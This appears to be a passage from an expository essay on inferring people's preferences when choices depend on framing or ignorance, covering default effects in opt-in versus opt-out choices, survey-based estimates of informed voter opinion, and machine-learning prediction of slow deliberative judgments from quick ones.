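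The method faces considerable practical obstacles. Unless the researcher knows a lot about people's values and how much effort it takes people to learn them, the guarantees hold only if bonuses grow without limit as the sample grows. The proofs also assume that participants start with the same beliefs about how the world might be. Camara and colleagues leave experiments to future work, so it isn't yet clear whether real people would study the product or just guess what others will say.

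The method also requires that each person can learn her own value at some finite cost, and that nobody else has relevant information that she cannot get. A week's trial may meet this condition for a subscription. The condition fails for the data box if the company has plans for the records that no customer can discover, and no bonus would make up for that.

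## Correcting choices that depend on how options are presented

A company is more likely to have records from two versions of a page than to pay customers to study its data policy. Suppose it shows some customers an empty box that they must tick to share their data with advertisers (opt-in), and shows others a ticked box that they must clear to refuse (opt-out). 40% share under opt-in and 65% under opt-out. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use these made-up figures to work out how much a company can learn about customers' preferences from such records, even though each customer sees only one version.

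The frame here is whether the box starts out ticked. A consistent chooser is someone who would choose the same option under every frame considered, which in this case means on both pages.

### Four assumptions

Goldin and Reck's method needs four assumptions, and each excludes something that could easily happen.

- The frame does not alter preferences. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't responding to a frame, because the season changes what she wants. The assumption also fails if customers take the ticked box as advice and come to prefer sharing because of it. It does allow a frame to make one option more of a nuisance to choose.
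- Customers see one page or the other as if by coin toss. This excludes records in which the company introduced the ticked box just as it began to attract younger customers who mind sharing less.
- Consistent choosers choose what they prefer. This excludes any mistake that a customer would make on both pages.
- The frame pulls everyone the same way. The ticked box may lead some people to share and have no effect on others, but it can't put anyone off. This excludes contrarians, who would tick an empty box but clear a ticked one, perhaps because they distrust whatever the company suggests.

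Under these assumptions, anyone who goes against the default must be a consistent chooser. A customer who ticks the empty box would also have left a ticked box alone, since the ticked box can only push her towards sharing. So the 40% who share under opt-in all prefer sharing. In the same way, the 35% who clear the ticked box would have left an empty box empty, so they all prefer privacy. The coin toss makes the two sets of customers alike, so both percentages apply to the whole customer base. Together they show that 75% of customers are consistent, and that the remaining 25% go along with whatever the default is. The proportion of consistent choosers who prefer sharing is

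$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.35} \approx 0.53.$$

The company still can't tell which customers are inconsistent, because their records look the same as those of customers who prefer sharing. Of the 65% who left the ticked box alone, people who prefer sharing make up 40 percentage points, and people who would also have left an empty box alone make up the other 25.

### What the other quarter might prefer

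Let $q$ be the proportion of inconsistent customers who prefer sharing. The proportion of all customers who prefer sharing is then

$$0.40 + 0.25q.$$

The overall figure is 60% if 80% of the inconsistent customers prefer sharing, and 45% if 20% do. The records fit any value of $q$, so the four assumptions only narrow the overall figure to between 40% and 65%. A majority of customers prefers sharing only if more than 40% of the inconsistent ones do.

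The 53% figure holds for all customers only if the inconsistent ones prefer sharing in the same proportion as the rest. That may be roughly true if people follow defaults because they never read web pages carefully, but the figure could be badly wrong if they don't much care about the outcome. Suppose that everyone would pay \$2 to avoid dealing with the box, that those who prefer privacy would all pay at least \$5 for it, and that those who prefer sharing value the discounts at between \$1 and \$10. Then everyone who prefers privacy would take the trouble to refuse, so the inconsistent quarter would consist entirely of people who mildly prefer sharing, and the true figure would be 65%.

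The range is much wider if the frame may pull people in different directions. At the extreme, all 35% who cleared the ticked box could be contrarians who would have ticked an empty one. They would then make up 35 points of the 40% who shared under opt-in, leaving only 5% who would share on both pages. The other 60% would follow the default, and nobody would refuse on both pages. The 95% who choose inconsistently could prefer either option, so the percentage of all customers who prefer sharing could be anything from 5% to 100%.

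Contrarians distort the estimate for consistent choosers less. They tick the empty box as often as they clear the ticked one, so mistaking them for consistent choosers pulls the estimate towards 50%. If 10% of customers were contrarians, 30% would consistently share and 25% would consistently refuse, so the true proportion of consistent choosers who share would be 30/55, or about 55%. For any possible number of contrarians, that proportion is at least 53%.

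A company can partly check for contrarians by comparing how each group of customers it can identify responds to the two pages. If any group shares less when the box starts ticked, the frame doesn't affect everyone in the same direction. Finding no such group is weaker evidence that there are no contrarians, since each group could contain a few who are outnumbered by people who follow the default.

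### Narrowing the range

An analyst can estimate what inconsistent customers prefer by matching them with consistent ones who have the same observed traits. Suppose half the customers are under 40. Of these, 60% share under opt-in and 70% under opt-out, so 90% are consistent, and two-thirds of the consistent ones prefer sharing. Of the older half, 20% share under opt-in and 60% under opt-out, so 60% are consistent, and a third of those prefer sharing. The overall sharing rates are still 40% under opt-in and 65% under opt-out. If inconsistent customers have the same preferences as consistent ones in their age group, half of all customers prefer sharing. This is lower than the 53% among consistent customers because four in five inconsistent customers are older.

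Matching works only if nothing else links consistency to preference within each group. Customers of the same age can still differ in how much they care. If those who care least mostly prefer sharing, as in the example of the \$2 nuisance, the matched estimate of how many customers prefer sharing will be too low.

The other way is to change how attentive people are. Goldin and Reck define a decision-quality instrument as something that changes how easily a frame sways people but not what they prefer. A company might simplify the form, or an experimenter might have people memorise a ten-digit number while they choose, to make them more suggestible.

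Suppose the company gives a random half of its customers a simpler form, and among them 45% share under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. The simpler form has raised the proportion of consistent customers from 75% to 95%, but the proportion who share on both pages has risen by only 5 points. So only a quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer sharing, compared with 53% of those who were consistent all along, and it would have been wrong to assume that the two groups were alike. The range for all customers also narrows to between 45% and 50%. Among consistent customers, the proportion who prefer sharing has fallen from 53% to 47%. If that trend continued in a straight line as the last 5% became consistent, the figure for all customers would be about 46%, but the data don't show that it would continue this way.

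This works only if the simpler form doesn't make anyone less consistent or change anyone's preference. A form that also explained who buys the data would fail, because some of the newly consistent customers might have changed their minds after reading the explanation. The company could look for such effects by trying the form in a setting where the default makes no difference. If the form changes choices there too, it is probably changing preferences.

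The instrument also has to affect many people. With 1,000 customers for each combination of form and default, the estimate of one quarter has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, according to the formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018). If the simpler form had made only 5% more customers consistent, the standard error would have been about 35 points, and the estimate would have been nearly useless.

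### Pension enrolment

Goldin and Reck applied the method to 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm, using data from an earlier study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea. In April 1998 the firm changed its pension plan for new employees from opt-in to opt-out. Enrolment was 49.1% among those hired under opt-in and 85.9% among those hired under opt-out. So 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of these preferred to enrol. The share of all employees who preferred to enrol depends on what one assumes about the inconsistent ones.

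| Assumption about employees | Inconsistent employees who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| The default may pull people in different directions | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| The default pulls everyone the same way | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Also, consistent employees are at least as likely to prefer enrolment as inconsistent ones | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| The default pulls everyone the same way, and preferences match within groups of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
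| The default pulls everyone the same way, and within those groups only strength of preference determines who is consistent | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The last two rows use very different assumptions about why people follow defaults, but the overall figure is well above half in both. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most employees preferred to enrol, provided that the consistent employees chose what they preferred.

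The other assumptions have some support. Employees hired before and after the change had similar observed characteristics. Enrolment was higher under opt-out in every demographic group, which is consistent with the assumption that the default moves everyone's choices in the same direction. If employees had taken automatic enrolment as advice, we would expect those whom the firm had not enrolled automatically to move their contributions to the default rate, but they didn't.

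Employees earning over \$50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under \$20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. Goldin and Reck therefore think it reasonable to assume that consistent employees were keener on the plan than inconsistent ones. But this evidence compares pay groups, and the relationship between consistency and preference could be different within a group.

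Among employees under 30 who earned less than \$20,000, most consistent choosers preferred not to enrol. They may have had a good reason, because although the firm added 50 cents to each dollar that employees contributed, up to a limit, they had to stay for two years to keep the firm's money. Goldin and Reck found that groups with more early leavers were much less likely to prefer enrolment. This supports that explanation but doesn't rule out impatience, because people who find it hard to save may also change jobs more often.

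### A bias that every frame shares

If impatience kept some employees out of the plan under both defaults, the method would count staying out as their preference. Suppose an employee can have \$80 now or \$100 next year, and she gives anything in the future only 70% of its weight. The \$100 is worth \$70 to her, so she takes the \$80 whichever option is the default. Because she is a consistent chooser, the method concludes that she prefers the \$80. But if the reduced weight is a mistake, she really prefers the \$100.

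Goldin and Reck recognise this problem and suggest varying the timing as well. The firm could offer some employees the same choice a year in advance, with \$80 in one year or \$100 in two. It could remove the effect of the default from each set of choices, then use the difference between the sets to estimate how much less weight people give to the future. Someone would still have to assume that this lower weight is the mistake, since behaviour alone cannot show that.

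The ranges can be wrong if the same bias affects people's choices on both pages. Suppose that half of the 40% who would share on both pages do so only because they wrongly believe that advertisers never learn their names. The true figure could then be as low as 20%, below the supposed minimum of 40%, and the company couldn't detect the error from its records. Goldin and Reck's method at best recovers the choices people would make without the framing effect, and those choices may still need correcting for ignorance.

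### Leaving conflicting choices unranked

A more cautious approach ranks two options only when a person chooses consistently between them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, say that a person unambiguously chooses one option over another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. A customer who would refuse on both pages unambiguously chooses privacy over sharing. If she would share on one page and refuse on the other, Bernheim and Rangel leave the two options unranked and don't try to infer which she prefers.

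Their rule never overrules a person's choices, and they prove that no other rule with this property can rank pairs of options that theirs leaves unranked. Their rule also can't produce a circular ranking, even when a person's choices from pairs are circular. Suppose the person with circular pizza preferences picks onions when offered all three toppings. She has then chosen onions when mushrooms were available, so she doesn't unambiguously choose mushrooms over onions, even though she picks mushrooms from that pair. This breaks the circle, and so would picking either of the other toppings.

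Applying the rule requires knowing how the same person would choose under every frame, but the company has seen each customer only once. Even with that knowledge, the rule would not rank the options for the quarter of customers who choose inconsistently. Goldin and Reck make stronger assumptions that let them draw some conclusions about both problems, but for groups rather than individual customers.

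Bernheim and Rangel would reduce the ambiguity by discarding choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. The choices these visitors make when they notice the traffic are clearly a better guide to what they want. Where the evidence is less clear, one might ask a person which of her choices should count, but her answer would be another choice that could depend on the conditions under which she made it.

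This would probably not help much with the data box. The company might use eye-tracking to show that many customers never looked at the ticked box, and then discard their choices. But customers who overlook a ticked box would probably also overlook an empty one, so the same evidence would cast doubt on the choices made on both pages. Goldin and Reck point out that where defaults affect choices, there is often little reason to believe that any observed frame leads everyone to choose what they prefer.

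### Is there a rational chooser underneath?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people whose choices depend on framing always have underlying preferences to discover. They argue that economists who treat framing effects as errors imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. These economists then try to work out what the agent wants without explaining how it reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

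In one experiment, some students received a coffee mug and said how much money they would need to give it back. Others, who had no mug, said how much money they would want instead of one. The median was \$7.12 in the first group and \$3.12 in the second. Being told that you already own a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether \$7.12 is too high or \$3.12 is too low.

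Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who chooses cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his pleasure and his health. If those facts don't determine how much health the pleasure is worth, he can eat whatever he feels like eating, which still depends on where the cake is. Infante and colleagues don't think he has made any error in reasoning. If a rational person had to rank the two foods anyway, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, and there is no reason to think that Joe had that ranking all along.

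In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that Joe's regret depends on context too, so regretting the cake doesn't establish that he really preferred the fruit, even if he cares about his health. In front of the mirror, he thinks about his waistline and wishes he had eaten fruit. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have sat in the cafeteria regretting the fruit. Asking him which Joe is his true self doesn't help if his answer also changes with the setting.

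This seems right about Joe, but it doesn't apply to every framing effect. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake. Likewise, some customers in the inconsistent quarter may have strong views on privacy but never have noticed the box, so the default hid their preference. Others may have noticed it, had no view and left it alone, and they may have no preference to find.

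Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, replied to Sugden's criticisms, and Thoma (2021) also defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach against them. That approach is less vulnerable than most, because Bernheim and Rangel take guidance from the choices themselves and don't claim to recover the objectives behind them. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, instead defends the idea of corrected preferences. He argues that one can explain it in terms of structural rationality, meaning how well a person's attitudes fit together, without supposing that there is a rational agent inside her. This may answer the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't settle which preference Joe should end up with, because he would be coherent whether he always preferred cake or always preferred fruit.

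Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor can adjust those answers to fit a standard model of choice and act on the result, as long as nobody claims the adjusted preferences were in the patient's mind.

### Making claims only about consistent choosers

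Goldin and Reck's method can avoid most of this objection if applied only to consistent choosers. They note that anyone who thinks inconsistent people have no preferences worth counting can stop the analysis there. The company would then report that 75% of customers would make the same choice on both pages and that 53% of those customers prefer sharing. It would attribute no preference to the other 25%.

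The result can differ a good deal from a simple average of the two frames. Suppose the pension firm had put automatic enrolment to a vote that needed 70% support, with a random half of the ballots marked "yes" in advance, and employees had voted as they enrolled. Overall support would have been 67.5%, so the proposal would have failed, even though support among consistent voters would have been 77.7%.

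But people can be identified as consistent only across the frames that someone has tested. If Joe chose the cake wherever it stood on the counter, he would count as a consistent chooser in the cafeteria, but he might still wish for fruit when he stood in front of the mirror. Testing more frames can only reduce the number of consistent choosers, and the ones who remain may be unusual people with very strong views.

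The restriction also leaves out the inconsistent quarter, the only customers whose choices depend on whether the company ticks the box in advance. The preferences of the other 75% are not direct evidence of what this quarter prefer. The company could instead make everyone choose between two empty boxes. Customers who had overlooked the old box could then say what they want, but those with no settled view might just pick whichever box came first.

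## Estimating what people would prefer if they knew more

Two empty boxes would stop the default from influencing customers, but a customer who wrongly believes that advertisers never learn her name would still base her choice on that belief. Political scientists have the same problem with voters, most of whom know little about most of the issues they vote on. Nobody can brief a whole electorate, so in the 1990s Larry Bartels, Michael Delli Carpini, Scott Keeter and Scott Althaus developed a way to estimate from ordinary surveys what the public would think if it knew more. They compared people who knew a lot about politics with otherwise similar people who knew little, and used the difference to adjust the survey answers of those who knew little.

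### How the calculation works

Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, divide the procedure into four steps. The researcher first scores each respondent's political knowledge, usually with civics questions such as who holds a certain office. She then fits a regression, a formula that estimates how likely people are to hold an opinion based on their score and traits such as age and income. Next, she sets everyone's score to the maximum, leaves their traits unchanged and recalculates each person's probability of holding the opinion. Finally, she averages these probabilities to estimate what share of an informed public would hold it. Political scientists call the difference between this estimate and the original survey result the information effect.

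A typical formula is

$$P(\text{support}) = \sigma\big(a + bk + c \cdot x + k\,(d \cdot x)\big),$$

where $k$ is the knowledge score, from 0 to 1, $x$ is the list of traits, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the models of noisy choice. A computer picks the $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that best fit the survey. The last term contains the interactions, which allow the same knowledge to make some kinds of people more favourable and others less so.

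In an invented example, a town plans to build a tram line and pay for it with a tax on property owners, but many voters don't know about the tax. Half of the voters rent their homes and half own them.

| | Renters | Owners | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Support among the uninformed | 30% | 70% | 38% |
| Support among the informed | 50% | 60% | 58% |
| Support in the survey | 34% | 62% | 48% |
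| Estimated support if everyone were informed | 50% | 60% | 55% |

Most voters surveyed oppose the tram, but the estimate is that most would support it if they knew more. Counting only the informed voters would put support at 58%, which is too high because four in five of them are owners. The method avoids this error by using informed renters to correct renters' opinions and informed owners to correct owners' opinions.

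In a simple linear model without the interactions, knowledge would have the same effect on everyone. That effect would be 5 points, halfway between the 20-point rise among renters and the 10-point fall among owners, and the estimate for the town would be 50.5% instead of 55%.

Changes in individual opinions also partly cancel out. The uninformed renters, who are 40% of the town, become 20 points more likely to support the tram, and the uninformed owners, who are 10% of it, become 10 points less likely. The average individual change, ignoring direction, is therefore 9 points, but total support rises by only 7.

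### What the estimates show

Bartels applied the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. According to *Uninformed votes* (1996), individual voters' probabilities of supporting a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points on average from what they would have been with full information. Much of this cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Bartels later wrote in *The Irrational Electorate* that the average gap between the actual popular vote and the estimated fully informed vote was three points, which is enough to swing a close election. He explains that the errors don't fully cancel out because millions of voters may misunderstand the same fact or see the same advert.

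Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen collect similar figures from other countries. The average effect was 2.3 points in six Canadian elections and 3.5 points in European Parliament elections in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. In six Swedish national elections, the parties of the right would have gained 2.7 points on average. Taken together, the effects don't favour any one side of politics.

Opinions on policy seem to change more than votes do. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) analysed policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American election surveys. He found that polls made the public look too progressive on some issues and too conservative on others. In a book five years later, he reported an average effect of 6.5 points on collective opinion and 12.8 points on individual opinion. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) summarises the direction of these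 effects, saying that an informed American public would be less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government.

The largest of these effects on a vote comes from Britain's 2016 referendum, in which 51.9% voted to leave the European Union. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen used a 2017 survey of 2,067 people that included six questions about politics. About a quarter of the sample answered all six correctly, which counted as being fully informed. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen estimate that support for leaving would have been 41.3% if everyone had done so.

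The 58.7% figure is uncertain. Ahlstrom-Vij had earlier used the same survey to estimate that 54.5% of informed voters would have chosen to remain. Both estimates put "remain" ahead, but the difference of about 4 points comes from how the researchers analysed the data, and it is larger than most information effects in ordinary elections. The interviewers also tested people's knowledge a year after the vote, so some of those who passed may have learned the answers after voting.

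### Whether informed people can stand in for uninformed ones

The method assumes that if uninformed people knew more, they would think like informed people with the same recorded traits. In the tram example, it assumes that the uninformed renters would think like the informed renters if they knew more.

Informed and uninformed renters might differ in other ways that affect their views. Suppose that learning about the tax changes nobody's mind, and that support for the tram depends on whether a renter already travels by bus. Of the bus passengers, 60% support the tram, compared with 20% of other renters. Bus passengers also read the free newspaper on board, so they make up three-quarters of informed renters but only a quarter of uninformed renters. Support is then 50% among informed renters and 30% among uninformed renters, as in the table. The method would predict that informing every renter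 would raise their support from 34% to 50%, but it would stay at 34%. The regression could have corrected for bus travel if the survey had included it, but no survey covers everything that might matter. Interest in politics is an obvious worry, because people who enjoy following the news may differ in temperament from people who don't.

Adding every available trait to the regression can also distort the estimate. Knowledge might affect someone's vote by changing which party they support. If so, comparing only supporters of the same party would hide part of the effect. But party members may also hear more about politics because they go to meetings, in which case leaving party out would attribute effects of membership to knowledge. Bartels left party out for the first reason, while Althaus kept it in. In the referendum study, holding party loyalty fixed changed the estimate for "leave" only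 slightly, from 41.3% to 42.2%.

Ahlstrom-Vij also sees this as a question about which of a person's traits to hold fixed. A model that holds none fixed gives everyone the average effect regardless of their differences, while holding all of a person's attitudes fixed rules out the possibility that knowledge could change her mind. He would hold her party and religion fixed but not, for example, an authoritarian disposition, because how far it develops may depend on what she learns. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it is partly a normative assumption. A voter who regards her party as one of her mistakes might not want it held fixed.

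#### Following the same voters

Sekhon, in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, makes the most detailed case against the assumption. He argues that a single survey rarely shows whether party loyalty came before or after knowledge, and that the few traits Bartels used predict votes poorly. Many people in the data cast votes to which the model gives a very low probability, and the usual fitting procedure gives those votes a lot of weight. When Sekhon refitted the model with a procedure that gives them less weight, the information effects disappeared. They also disappeared when he kept the usual procedure but added party, ideology and interactions between the traits. He doesn't consider either version the right analysis, but the results show how much the original finding depends on the choice of model.

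Sekhon's method uses data from repeated survey interviews with the same people. Suppose Jane becomes better informed during a campaign. Sekhon looks for another voter who gave similar answers in the first interview, including the same party loyalty and the same previous vote, but whose level of knowledge stayed the same. He matched people on several hundred variables. If knowledge affects votes, Jane and her match should start to differ in how they vote.

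In the United States, attentive and inattentive voters had different voting preferences in September, but by election day the difference was no longer statistically significant. In Mexico's 2000 election the difference remained. Sekhon suggests that parties, interest groups and polls in established democracies give inattentive voters enough cues to vote like attentive ones, and that newer democracies lack such institutions or have weaker ones.

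This is better evidence of what learning does during a campaign than a single survey is. It is weaker evidence of what people would prefer if fully informed, since Jane may have learned a few things in two months and still know far less than someone who has followed politics for twenty years. Matching on party also removes any effect that earlier knowledge had on which party she chose. Cues are also easy to use in a presidential vote, because the ballot names the party. A voter deciding on a tram tax may have no cue as convenient. Sekhon adds that informed and uninformed voters may agree and both be mistaken.

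He also distinguishes how Jane would vote if she knew more from who would win if everyone knew more. With a fully informed electorate, parties would choose different candidates and campaign differently, and nobody has a good model of how. This is a serious objection to forecasting an informed election. It matters less for estimating idealised preferences, because one can ask which of the options actually on the ballot each voter would prefer if they knew more.

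### What a knowledge test measures

Even a perfect comparison would only show what people think when they do well on the test. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) instead studied the effect of knowing specific facts, such as whether the crime rate has gone up or down and how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. He used ordinary surveys and randomised experiments, and hidden traits such as bus travel or an interest in politics can't explain the experimental results. Not knowing such facts led many Americans to hold views they would not otherwise have held, and the usual measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture this effect.

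In the invented town, suppose the survey tested renters on the names of politicians. Half of the top scorers have heard about the tax. The tram has the support of 65% of those who have heard and 35% of those who haven't. Overall, 50% of top scorers support it, so the method predicts 50% support among all renters. If every renter learned about the tax and reacted as the top scorers who know about it did, 65% would support the tram.

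Gilens also found that specific facts had the greatest effect on people with the most general knowledge, probably because they could see what the facts implied. So giving people facts does not fully substitute for general knowledge. A renter who learns about the tax but doesn't know how the council sets its budget may not realise how little of the cost would reach her. An experiment measures what people think after hearing one fact, while the regression estimates what they would think if they were generally well informed. A person's preference may differ between these two ideal conditions.

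People who know more about politics in general can be more likely to get a particular question wrong. Bartels describes a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, when it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. He notes that such partisan mistakes are often most common among people who do well on factual questions about politics. If the regression assigns everyone the opinions of high scorers, those opinions may reflect the high scorers' mistakes as well as their knowledge.

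Some groups may also do well on a test for reasons unrelated to how much they know about the issue. People who guess get more right answers than people who say they don't know. Suppose that a quarter of the top-scoring renters are lucky guessers, and that 30% of them support the tram, the same share as among other uninformed renters. If 50% of all top-scoring renters support it, then about 57% of the informed ones must, so the method's estimate for renters is about 7 points too low. Informed people who score badly distort the estimate less, provided they think like the informed people who score well.

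That condition fails if the test measures only one kind of knowledge. Someone who knows what it is like to go hungry or suffer racism may be unable to name the foreign minister. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the regression holds income and race fixed, and so keeps the knowledge that usually comes with them. This helps only partly, because a poor person who has time to follow politics may have had an easier life than one who works two jobs, and the method uses the first person's opinions to correct the second's.

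There is better evidence that the tests measure something relevant. Scores from as few as five questions correlate with interviewers' separate judgments of how informed people are, and with how much people take part in politics. Althaus also estimates that knowledge changes individual opinions most among groups that other evidence suggests are less informed, such as people who left school early. Sekhon tried three kinds of measure, including questions about the campaign itself, and reached much the same conclusions with each, so the choice among general tests may not matter much. But Gilens's results suggest that all such tests can miss a fact that would change people's minds about a particular policy.

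### A check against a deliberative poll

One way to test the regression is to inform some of the people whose opinions it adjusts. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared the regression's estimates with the results of a deliberative poll of the same respondents. The two methods gave broadly similar results across a range of policies. In both, political awareness strongly affected individual opinions. Most of these effects cancelled out in the total, but collective opinion still shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues.

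The agreement between the two methods is the best reply to the case against the assumption, because they have different weaknesses. The regression compares different people, who may differ in ways nobody recorded. The deliberative poll compares the same people before and after they deliberate, but the organisers or other participants may influence them. An interest in politics or a persuasive moderator would not easily produce the same shift in both. The agreement is also more impressive because Althaus had argued that a few days of briefing can't give people the habits of thought that well-informed people acquire over years.

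Still, broad similarity is a fairly weak test when most collective shifts are small. If one method finds a one-point shift on most issues and the other finds a two-point shift, their results will look alike even if neither has much to do with what people would prefer. The issues where both predict a large shift are more informative. Agreement about totals also doesn't show that the regression is right about individuals. It could predict that renters will move up and owners down when the reverse happens, and still get the town's total about right.

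How much this matters depends on what people use the estimates for. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen recommend them as a diagnostic tool, so that a politician who claims to be carrying out the will of the people has to consider whether a result depended on ignorance. A rough estimate may be enough for this. Ahlstrom-Vij's earlier proposal, "modelled democracy", goes much further. Everyone would vote and take a knowledge test, and the model's estimate of their informed preferences would decide the election. He presents this as a radical idea that deserves investigation but isn't ready for use.

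Both works argue that correcting votes in this way would be fairer to disadvantaged people, who are less likely to have the information they need to vote for what they want. That is true if other renters would vote like informed renters once they had the same information. If they wouldn't, the model replaces the votes of most renters with the opinions of an informed minority.

### Bounds that need no knowledge test

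An approach from econometrics doesn't use the test. Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, assume nothing about how much each voter knew. Their method therefore gives a range of possible answers, which makes it another case of partial identification.

A simplified version works for the invented town, where 48% of voters support the tram. Suppose that each voter would gain or lose the same amount from it and supports it if she thinks she is more likely to gain. Suppose too that voters' beliefs are right on average, so that of all the people who think they have a 70% chance of gaining, 70% really would gain. Then at least half of the supporters must really stand to gain, since otherwise some of them would have had reason to oppose the tram. By the same reasoning, at most half of the opponents would gain. With complete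 information, support would therefore lie between

$$0.48 \times \tfrac12 = 24\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.48 + 0.52 \times \tfrac12 = 74\%.$$

The range contains the regression's 55%, but it also contains large majorities on either side.

Real elections have several parties, and voters differ in what they want. Gualdani and Sinha handle this by imagining an adviser who knows everything and recommends a vote to each person. The adviser may use any rule, as long as each person, knowing the rule and their own recommendation, would find it best to follow that recommendation. An earlier theorem shows that the voting patterns such advisers could produce are exactly those that voters could produce with any amount of private information. The researcher can take a proposed set of preferences and starting beliefs and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether some adviser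 could have produced the real votes. If none could, she rejects the proposal. For each remaining proposal, she calculates how people would vote if they knew everything, and the results form the range of estimates.

Gualdani and Sinha estimated how people would have voted in the 2017 British general election if they had known more, using the same British Election Study survey as the referendum estimates. They assumed that voters knew how far each party stood from them on a few prominent issues, but might be uncertain about the candidates' qualities and about more technical policies. With complete information, fewer people would have abstained, and the Conservatives and Labour would both have lost vote share. Gualdani and Sinha also repeated the analysis assuming that every voter knew everything about these uncertain matters, and again assuming that every voter knew nothing about them. Several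 conclusions about what voters wanted held under those assumptions but were unclear without them.

Sekhon's objection doesn't apply to this method, because it doesn't assume that informed people can stand in for uninformed ones. It still needs a model of what voters want, in this case that they prefer parties whose positions are close to their own. It also assumes that voters start from common beliefs and revise them correctly as they learn. These assumptions allow for any amount of ignorance but are poorly suited to cases where many people share the same mistake. If a rumour convinced most of the town that the tram would cost nothing, more than half of its supporters could be wrong to think they would gain from it, and informed support could be below the supposed minimum of 24%.

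The council could at least find out more about the effect of the tax by writing to a random half of voters to explain who would pay it. It would then not have to rely on the informed renters or on the assumption that beliefs are right on average, but it would need another letter for every other fact that might change people's minds.

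## Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

A voter can read a letter about the tram tax in a minute but might need an evening to work out whether the tram is worth the money. Few people would spend an evening on a survey question, though many would give quick answers to dozens. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict what people would conclude if they took longer, using many quick answers and a few slow ones.

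Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* calls a judgment fast if it takes about 30 seconds or less, and slow if it may involve long reasoning, research or discussion. If checking a lecture for errors takes five hours, collecting a million such checks is infeasible, whereas websites already have vast numbers of clicks and "likes". Quick answers are useful because people can usually give a rough answer early and improve it as they go. In the paper's example, Alice judges Mitt Romney's claim that he cut the size of government in Massachusetts. She thinks it 50% likely to be true after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after five minutes and 0% after days of research.

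### The 2018 experiment

Let $h(q,u,t)$ be the probability that person $u$ gives to the statement in question $q$ at time $t$, where $t$ is 0 for a fast answer, 1 for a medium one and 2 for a slow one. The task is to predict $h(q,u,2)$ for a test set $T$ of question–person pairs. The score is the mean squared error,

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,u)\in T}\big[h(q,u,2)-\hat h(q,u,2)\big]^2,$$

where $\hat h$ is the prediction. Predicting 70% for someone who ends up at 90% adds an error of 0.04, whether or not the statement is true.

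The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, mostly volunteers who wanted to improve their judgment. Some questions were estimation problems, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. People had 15 seconds for a fast answer, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to revise it again, and they could not look anything up. Others were claims by American politicians and journalists. The periods for these were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and people could search the web.

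The researchers hid most of their slow judgments to imitate a project that can collect only a few. When they hid the most, 90% of the question–person pairs in the training data kept only the fast answer, 7% kept the fast and medium answers, and 3% kept all three. They also removed each person's own medium answer to any test question, and removed the person's fast answer 80% of the time. Most predictions therefore had to rely on other people's answers to the question.

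A hierarchical regression did best overall. For each question, it pools everyone's answers and fits a straight line to how they change over time. If the fast answers average 55% and the medium ones 65%, the line predicts 75% for the slow ones. The regression is "hierarchical" because each question's line also depends on the answers to other questions, so a question with only a few answers gets a line closer to the typical one. The main alternative was matrix factorisation, a standard method for recommending films, which describes each person and each question by a few numbers and predicts an answer from how well the two sets of numbers match.

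| Mean squared error | Estimation, all slow labels | Estimation, most hidden | Political claims, all slow labels | Political claims, most hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

When most slow labels were hidden, the regression kept about 60% of its advantage over always answering 50% on estimation questions. This is mildly encouraging, but the advantage was small. An error of 0.098 means that predictions were typically off by about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always answering 50%. On political claims, the gain was barely 2 points. The comparison also lacks a regression trained only on the few visible slow labels, so we can't tell how much the fast answers contributed.

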